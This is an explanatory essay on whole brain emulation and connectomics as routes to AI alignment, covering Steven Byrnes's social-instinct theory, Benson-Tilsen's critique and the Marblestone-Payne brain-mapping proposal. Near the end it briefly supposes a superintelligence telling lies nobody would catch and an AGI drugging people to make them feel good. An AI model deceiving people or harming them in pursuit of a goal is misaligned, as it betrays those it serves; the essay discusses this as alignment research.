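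Another example is the aversion that people and animals develop to a food that seems to have made them ill. It forms when nausea comes a few hours after eating, but not after a few minutes or a few days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. Two molecular processes start there 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends about 3 hours after the taste, and the other about 8 hours after it.

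Suppose an animal tries a new food at noon. At 12:05 neither process has started, at 2 pm both are active, at 6 pm only one is, and by midnight both have stopped. An experimenter who assumes that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds could test the same cell at these times, get different results, and not know why. An emulation could do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes affect thinking, since an idea used three hours ago is easier to recall than one last used yesterday.

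His other examples include unusual three-way synapses and receptors that can change almost anything about a cell over almost any period. Copying is attractive mainly because a few standard kinds of neuron might make up all the brain's many circuits, but his examples together undermine that idea. If there are about as many kinds of component as circuits, copying the components saves little work.

Attempts to simulate real animals have had mixed results. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome for nearly four decades. According to the memo, the most advanced simulation reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn. Davidad knows this history well and was still hopeful about emulating humans. A team also simulated a fruit fly's whole brain from its connectome, using one simple electrical model for every neuron, and the results were surprisingly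 good. Shuffling the strengths of the connections changed the activity considerably, which suggests that the map had captured something real about the brain. But the simulated fly had no body, and the simple model leaves out the slow processes in Byrnes's examples.

A researcher who had tried to reverse-engineer social behaviour in mice told Byrnes that the work felt hopeless. The researcher expected it to take roughly forever, whereas correcting the errors of a simple simulation would "merely take a really, really long time". Byrnes has shown that copying a brain without understanding it is very hard, but he has not shown that his own route is faster.

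In a comment on the November 2023 post, one reader proposed emulating a mouse without modelling its neurons. Researchers would fill the mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, build a detailed simulation of the enclosure, and train an artificial network to control a digital mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. Other commenters doubted that matching an animal's behaviour would reproduce its consciousness. It might also fail to reproduce the animal's motives, because two minds that act alike in every recorded situation can still act differently in an unrecorded one.

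Byrnes stressed that he, Hanson and davidad could agree on the first step, getting a human connectome. The commenter's plan would need brain scans only at its later stage.

### What emulation still requires

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Max Schons and Isaak Freeman began planning in November 2024, reviews the field's progress and proposes emulating small animals first, because researchers can both map their whole brains and record activity across them. Researchers would use these animals to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply this to larger brains. There is some evidence that this can work. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. According to the report, researchers will probably never be able to record a whole human brain cell by cell, so a human emulation would depend heavily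 on such predictions.

Most of this work concerns a brain with frozen connections. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory. To model learning, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days, but the methods that image synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Learning is also the part of the problem most useful to AGI developers, so it is unlikely that emulation researchers alone would have a solution.

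Schons guesses that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s if work on smaller brains succeeds, but says this could be off by 20 to 50 years. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It also estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, helped with everything. Learning the rules by which neurons work would take 3 to 12 months, partly because laboratory neurons need time to mature. Testing on mice and scanning a human brain would each take another 2 to 4 months, for a total of 7 to 20 months. A connectome made in advance would remove only the scanning step, leaving 5 to 16 months of work during which AGI would already exist.

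### Partial emulations

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026) thinks a finished emulation would be very good for humanity but that trying to make one is dangerous. A project would first produce many partial emulations, by which he means anything on a computer that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers, who would need the result to be capable but not necessarily human, would take these pieces and fill the gaps with machine learning. He therefore thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and he expects most projects to end up in that range.

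People building brain emulations would be tempted to fill gaps in the same way. Benson-Tilsen imagines a copy that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts, which would remove the reason for trusting it. The copy drifts because its makers trained its learning rules to work well but couldn't check that those rules matched a human's.

One commenter replied that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from the brain. Benson-Tilsen has a strong answer, which is that people who hope an emulation will rescue humanity must believe it could do something important that existing AI cannot. If they are right, a nearly finished emulation would put part of that ability within reach of AI developers. His argument is weakest on the historical record, because he concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. He attributes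 this to how little neuroscience has achieved.

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at emulation. They disagree about connectomics, which Benson-Tilsen tentatively exempts from his argument. He argues that whoever completes an emulation must have had something powerful shortly before, whichever piece of research supplied it. A project that only makes maps will never complete an emulation, so this reasoning does not apply to it. To extend the argument to mapping, he would need separate evidence that the maps help AI developers, and he says he does not know whether they would. But he thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier.

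Byrnes replies, as he did in 2023, that more maps would add little to what neuroscientists already know about how the cortex learns. He also doubts that developers could exploit a copy they did not understand, because simulating a machine's smallest parts is very slow. Even the fastest computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a 1972 video game, in real time.

The exemption seems secure for a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but less so for a complete human connectome meant for emulation. A complete connectome has to include the cortex, which holds much of what the person has learned, and the emulation can't think until somebody adds the learning algorithm. At that point the work becomes the kind of project that both men oppose. Byrnes could say that other people will discover the algorithm anyway, so the stored map would only help emulation catch up. That would make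 the map fairly harmless, but it would also mean that emulation could not arrive much before AGI.

The two also differ over how much risk to accept. Benson-Tilsen distrusts anyone who offers to speed up AI slightly in return for a large gain in safety, because people have made such offers before with bad results. He compares this to a used-car lot, where one of the deals may be good but the buyer cannot tell which. He also thinks that treaties and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, so he has more to lose from a leak. Byrnes considers a long delay very unlikely and wants to judge each project on its merits.

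### Byrnes gives up on emulation

In a later comment under a post about the fruit fly simulation, Byrnes wrote that he did not expect brain emulation to happen at all, or at least not before superintelligence. He now called it impossible to copy a brain without understanding it. He thought reverse-engineering would work given unlimited time, but would reveal how to build superintelligence long before the emulation was ready, and the method would leak or the project would use it. He thought it more likely that somebody else would build superintelligence first by an unrelated route. He said he spent very little time thinking about emulation.

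His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, starts from a scenario in which attempts to pause AI have failed, and so has any plan to fall back on emulation. A research group has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has a powerful brain-like AGI with no concern for people. Other groups will probably have one within a year or two, perhaps within months. The group asks Byrnes what to write in the reward function. He chose this scenario as a problem to work on, not as a forecast, but it fits the expectation in his comment.

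Without emulation, the 2023 case can no longer rely on emulation arriving at about the same time as brain-like AGI, or on what people might have done if it came a year or two earlier. The case also loses its best reason for mapping a whole human cortex. Whatever such a map revealed about learning would bring AGI closer, and the chance of an emulation no longer offsets that harm. The case for connectomics now depends on understanding innate drives, and therefore on maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

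## Mapping reward circuits in practice, 2024 to 2026

In August 2025 Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who help run brain-mapping organisations, asked the US Congress to fund something close to the maps Byrnes wanted. They published their proposal, *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, through the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and listed Byrnes's 2022 series as further reading. "Alignment" means giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. They proposed spending $150 million over five years to map the connectomes of five small-mammal brains.

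Marblestone and Payne argue that AI developers shape their systems with crude rewards, such as people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Structures deep in the mammalian brain send out many reward signals, some of them competing, that push the animal towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of these structures for any mammal, and the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave them out. Marblestone and Payne hope that such a diagram would give AI labs a reference design.

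They have today's leading AI models in mind, which goes further than Byrnes. In Asterisk, Marblestone conceded that Byrnes's model of the brain doesn't have much to offer AI safety if LLMs can reach general intelligence just by getting larger.

### Five brains in five years

The brains would come from four species. A male and a female laboratory mouse would provide the baseline. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, and tree shrews are highly territorial and closer to primates. Naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies where one female breeds, so evolution may have given them an unusual set of social rewards.

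Marblestone and Payne want to see which circuits all the animals share and which differ. The differences will be hard to interpret, because a naked mole-rat differs from a mouse in eyesight and burrowing as well as social life, and one brain cannot show what is typical of a species. In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone suggests a better version of the idea, comparing related species with different social instincts. The prairie vole has close relatives that do not form pairs, such as the meadow vole, but none of them is on the list.

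The yearly plan is:

- **Year 1:** install the microscopes and release images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain.
- **Year 2:** finish the male mouse, with the major neurotransmitters and cell types marked.
- **Year 3:** label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that any AI lab can use.
- **Year 4:** add the three other species and invite alignment researchers to a public event to search for steering circuits.
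- **Year 5:** complete the data, open the facility to outside users and plan medical and computing spin-offs with federal agencies.

The plan gives no date for the female mouse. About $50 million would go on equipment and $100 million on running costs.

Both authors disclose a stake in the idea. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up nonprofit start-ups that each pursue a single engineering goal for a few years and then wind down. Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio, which is developing the mapping method. They want a sibling organisation to do the work. They know the technology very well, but they have an incentive to be optimistic about its price.

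Congress does not appear to have funded the project, and the Institute for Progress still invites people who want to build it to get in touch. The closest publicly funded effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The agency expects the programme to last ten years. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* shows that in 2026 it was still seeking proposals to develop the necessary technology, with deadlines running to February 2027.

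### Why proofreading is the bottleneck

Most connectomes so far have been made with electron microscopes. The brain's finest wires are too thin for an ordinary light microscope, but electrons show far more detail because their wavelength is much shorter than light's. Electrons don't travel far into tissue, so technicians typically cut the brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, photograph each slice and line up the pictures. Software then traces every wire from one picture to the next.

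The software makes two main kinds of mistake. In a false split it records one wire as two, and in a false merge it joins two wires into one. A single false merge can attach a long branch to the wrong neuron, so people have to check the results by eye. In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads connectomics at Google, and the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman describe how AI has sped up the tracing, but they write that the software is still imperfect.

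Proofreading the map of the fruit fly's brain, which has 140,000 neurons, took about 33 years of human work. In *Barcoding Brains*, Balwit puts the map's total cost at more than $40 million and attributes about 95% of it to proofreading. Those figures do not fit with the 33 years, because together they imply that each year of proofreading cost over $1 million. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. If proofreading time grew in proportion, the 33-year figure would imply 16,500 years of work for one mouse.

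E11 Bio's method, PRISM, expands brain tissue so that researchers can trace its wiring with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak a slab of tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly, separating wires that were too close together to distinguish. Tissue that swells fivefold in each direction takes up 125 times its original volume.

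The method also gives neurons barcodes. Before removing the brain, researchers inject harmless viruses that carry instructions for small protein tags. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the viruses and makes the corresponding tags. They later wash the tissue with one set of glowing antibodies after another, and each antibody sticks to its own tag. If a wire seems to stop at a damaged spot and another starts just beyond it, matching barcodes suggest they belong to the same cell. A barcode that changes partway along a wire suggests that two cells were wrongly joined.

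According to Balwit, E11 can produce more than 100,000 combinations of tags. Seventeen tags would be enough for that, since each can be present or absent and 2^17 is about 131,000. But with 100,000 barcodes and 70 million neurons, about 700 neurons would share each barcode on average. This hardly matters if they are far apart. However, long wires pass many other cells, so a whole brain may need more tags, each of which would double the number of combinations.

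### What a map would cost and when it might arrive

Marblestone and Payne say that the new methods could cut the price of a mouse connectome from about $1 billion to closer to $30 million. Balwit cites higher figures for both, with a projection of $10 billion from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, and a target of $100 million from E11 itself.

Whether $30 million is realistic depends on proofreading. At $50,000 per year of work, $30 million would buy 600 years of proofreading if it paid for nothing else, so proofreading would have to become at least 27 times as efficient as it was for the fly. One researcher estimated that barcodes reduce the software's errors about fivefold. If proofreading time fell by as much, a mouse brain would still take 3,300 years of work, and proofreading one brain would cost more than the budget for all five. Reaching the $30 million price therefore depends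 on further improvements in the software.

E11 Bio has tried the method only on a small scale. It released PRISM in October 2025, and its *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows some of the neurons in 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimetres) of mouse hippocampus. The proposed project's first-year sample would be 1,000 times as large as this sample, and a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times as large.

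Connectomics has sped up before. The first worm connectome took a decade, but by 2021 researchers had completed eight more in two years. Jain and Lichtman count this as a 40-fold speedup, though it took about 40 years to achieve.

In 2023 Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s. The Princeton software engineer who agreed with him about the hypothalamus thought these dates were too early. Colleagues there expected a whole mouse connectome to take roughly a decade, and even that was somewhat optimistic. Primates might follow within a few decades. The engineer expected AGI to arrive well before brain emulation. Byrnes answered that he had stated a hope, not a forecast. He agreed that existing methods could not scale that far but thought new ones, such as E11's barcodes, might.

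The engineer's dates have held up better. Jain and Lichtman wrote in 2026 that many labs were still working out how to map the whole mouse brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports a complete map of a male fruit fly. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fly connectome and now wants to use the technology across biology. A primate map before 2030 looks very unlikely.

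Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate human brains, aims to move faster. In what appears to be a preview of its website, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, Eon promises an engineering sprint instead of "a decades-long research program". Its staff includes a specialist in expanding tissue and Philip Shiu, first author of the fruit fly simulation paper. The company plans to trace a full connectome, add learned models of the neurons and run the result in real time. No one has yet traced a full connectome for a mouse.

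A human brain has about 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At $30 million per mouse brain's worth of tissue, mapping it would cost $60 billion. But Byrnes's argument no longer depends on mapping the whole brain. The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, only a few times the volume of a mouse brain. The brainstem is bigger, but together they are a small part of the brain. Mapping only these regions would cost far less and avoid publishing new details of the cortex.

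Only living cells can make the barcodes, so E11's current method would not work on a brain donated after death. Researchers would have to trace human tissue without barcodes or find another way to add them.

### Who else would use the maps

Marblestone and Payne want to publish everything, so people trying to make AI more powerful could use the maps too. They expect the US Department of Energy's researchers to use the wiring as a template for energy-efficient chips, and they list training in "brain-inspired AI engineering" among the benefits. In its job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist* (2026), E11 Bio names "neuro-inspired computing" as one of the fields it expects to transform.

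More efficient chips are a fairly mild concern for Byrnes, who does not expect computing power to hold AGI back. He worries more about people learning the brain's algorithms.

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk partly supports Byrnes's view that the brain's rewards are the thing to study. It divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, which include rewards. Marblestone thinks modern AI has substantially mastered the first two, and expects neuroscience to contribute most to the third.

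But better training signals could also make an AI more capable. Marblestone suggests that evolution gave animals rewards for play and exploration because these teach skills the animal will need later, and that other inborn signals direct a baby's attention to faces and voices. Byrnes thinks an AGI may need something like curiosity to become intelligent. A map of the steering regions might show how the brain produces both curiosity and sympathy, and a company could copy the curiosity and ignore the sympathy. Byrnes treats knowledge of drives as almost purely protective, which is wrong for drives like curiosity that could also help an AI learn.

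The start-up Flourish is a more direct challenge. According to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, it has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, to build AI models inspired by the brain. Wired, which broke the story, called the project a hunt for the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish plans a neuroscience lab with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers think are important for processing information. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* confirms that Flourish uses connectomics to design new AI architectures.

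Flourish says it aims to use much less energy, but it also plans a model that can learn continuously, an ability Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI. Its investors are betting that the cortex's wiring can improve AI, whereas Byrnes said in 2023 that mapping more of it would add little. Their investment shows that people with money and expertise will search cortical maps for an algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the maps will yield one, since investors often back ideas that fail.

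Marblestone and Payne thought private companies were unlikely to pay for an open connectome, because no single company could capture most of the benefit. Flourish is consistent with that, since it can keep what it learns. Its lab will work on the cortex. If private money pays for research on the cortex while research on the hypothalamus awaits funding from Congress, scientists are more likely to understand the cortex first, which is the order Byrnes feared.

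A public map of the steering regions would then do more good and might add little to the danger. A public map of a whole mouse brain would give Flourish and everyone else free data on a large amount of cortex, and some of them would publish what they found. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that most groups working towards brain-like AGI, including his own employer, Astera, are committed to releasing their ideas and code openly.

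AI may also learn more from cortical maps than people can. Jain and Lichtman want to train models on connectomes to discover the brain's "design principles" and to predict how signals pass through a cortical column. Such a model might find patterns missing from the papers on which Byrnes based his low opinion of further cortical maps.

The same tools could be applied to the hypothalamus, but they would help Byrnes less. Jain and Lichtman want to judge understanding by whether a model can predict and simulate a circuit, even if no person can follow how it works, but someone who wants to keep sympathy and remove jealousy needs an explanation they can edit.

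### What a map could check in Byrnes's theory

In 2024 Byrnes published a theory of how the brain produces social instincts, and in May 2026 he revised it as *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The theory is meant to explain how inborn circuits can respond to learned concepts, so that helping a friend feels good and an insult hurts.

Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben trap his finger in a door. In simplified form, Byrnes's explanation goes like this:

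1. Inborn detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and register that she is looking at a person.
2. Her Thought Assessors have learned from her own injuries which patterns in her cortex go with pain.
3. When she thinks about Ben's pain, some of the same patterns become active for a moment, and the Thought Assessors report this to the Steering Subsystem.
4. A circuit there combines the report with the sign that a person is present and with whether Ana regards Ben as a friend. It sends a negative reward, and Ana wants Ben to feel better.

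Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward, and it also makes a friend's happiness pleasant. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when Ben is thinking about Ana, so his admiration feels good to her and his contempt feels bad. Byrnes traces pride, status-seeking and the wish to follow norms to Approval Reward. Both rewards reverse for enemies, producing pleasure in their suffering and a desire to provoke them. He would leave these two reversed forms out of an AGI if possible.

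A connectome could test parts of this by showing whether pathways from the brainstem's detectors and from the Thought Assessors meet at the same cells in the hypothalamus, and whether those cells connect to the brain's reward system. Byrnes also suspects that separate groups of cells handle friends and enemies, so a map that showed only one group would count against that idea. Failing to find a pathway would be more informative than finding one, since many other theories would also predict such connections.

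A map could not show the difference between Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, because in Byrnes's theory they use the same wiring. It also wouldn't show what a learned neuron represents, or how the brainstem changes the speed of learning, which is also part of the theory. Answering those questions requires recordings and experiments on live animals. Such experiments have already identified hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating in mice without a whole-brain map. Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's ideas without a more unified map would be "something of a fishing expedition", but he expects even mapping megaprojects to take more than a few years to produce results.

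Byrnes cares less about some of what a map would reveal than he did in 2023. He thinks AGI developers could detect faces and speech with ordinary machine learning, so they would not need the brainstem's method. He believes play, loneliness and love have their own circuits, but he sees basically no use for them in alignment. This weakens the case for studying how prairie voles bond, although he thinks love works on principles similar to those of the two rewards he cares about. Approval Reward may be the hardest to study in any of the five brains, since nobody knows whether a mouse or a vole cares what others think of it.

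### Byrnes turns from neuroscience to design

After publishing his theory in 2024, Byrnes "sensed diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience", as he wrote at the end of 2025 in *My AGI safety research*. He had a rough account of the social instincts and wanted to work out what they would do in an AGI. He found this much harder than neuroscience, which has plenty of experiments to draw on and questions that definitely have answers. He no longer thought gaps in neuroscience were his main obstacle. This was a judgement about the best use of his own time, based on working from published papers, and new maps could still give him or someone else fresh evidence.

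Byrnes's biggest worry about the social-instinct route was that the instincts may work well only in someone who thinks at human speed, lives in human society and has roughly as much power as other people. Developers may be unable to give an AGI similar conditions.

In the July 2026 *Notes*, he argues both sides of this. When he is tempted to lie, he notices that he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would catch, so the same motive might not restrain it. But he also fears being caught in lies that would upset no one, and he happily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his honesty comes mostly from pride in being honest, and that such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power but will not do so automatically.

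Sympathy alone would also be dangerous, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and drug them. Byrnes hopes that pride and respect for other people's wishes, which he traces to Approval Reward, would prevent this. He does not know how strong each reward should be.

A map of five animals cannot answer these questions, because none of the animals has had that kind of power. Marblestone similarly concedes in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. A circuit diagram could still help in one way. Byrnes wonders whether people stay decent only if they sometimes face a real chance of getting caught. If so, he would like to know the mechanism responsible, in case developers can adjust it.

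Byrnes next plans to compare his theory with the large research literature on human personality. He thinks people differ partly because their genes set the strength of each innate drive differently, and he wants to know which settings produce an adult who cares about the truth and respects what others want. That would help developers choose the settings for an AGI. He also lacks a detailed model of human emotions and moods, and says a complete human connectome "plus a ton of interpretative labor" could maybe provide one. Without the connectome, he hopes studying personality will get him at least part of the way there.
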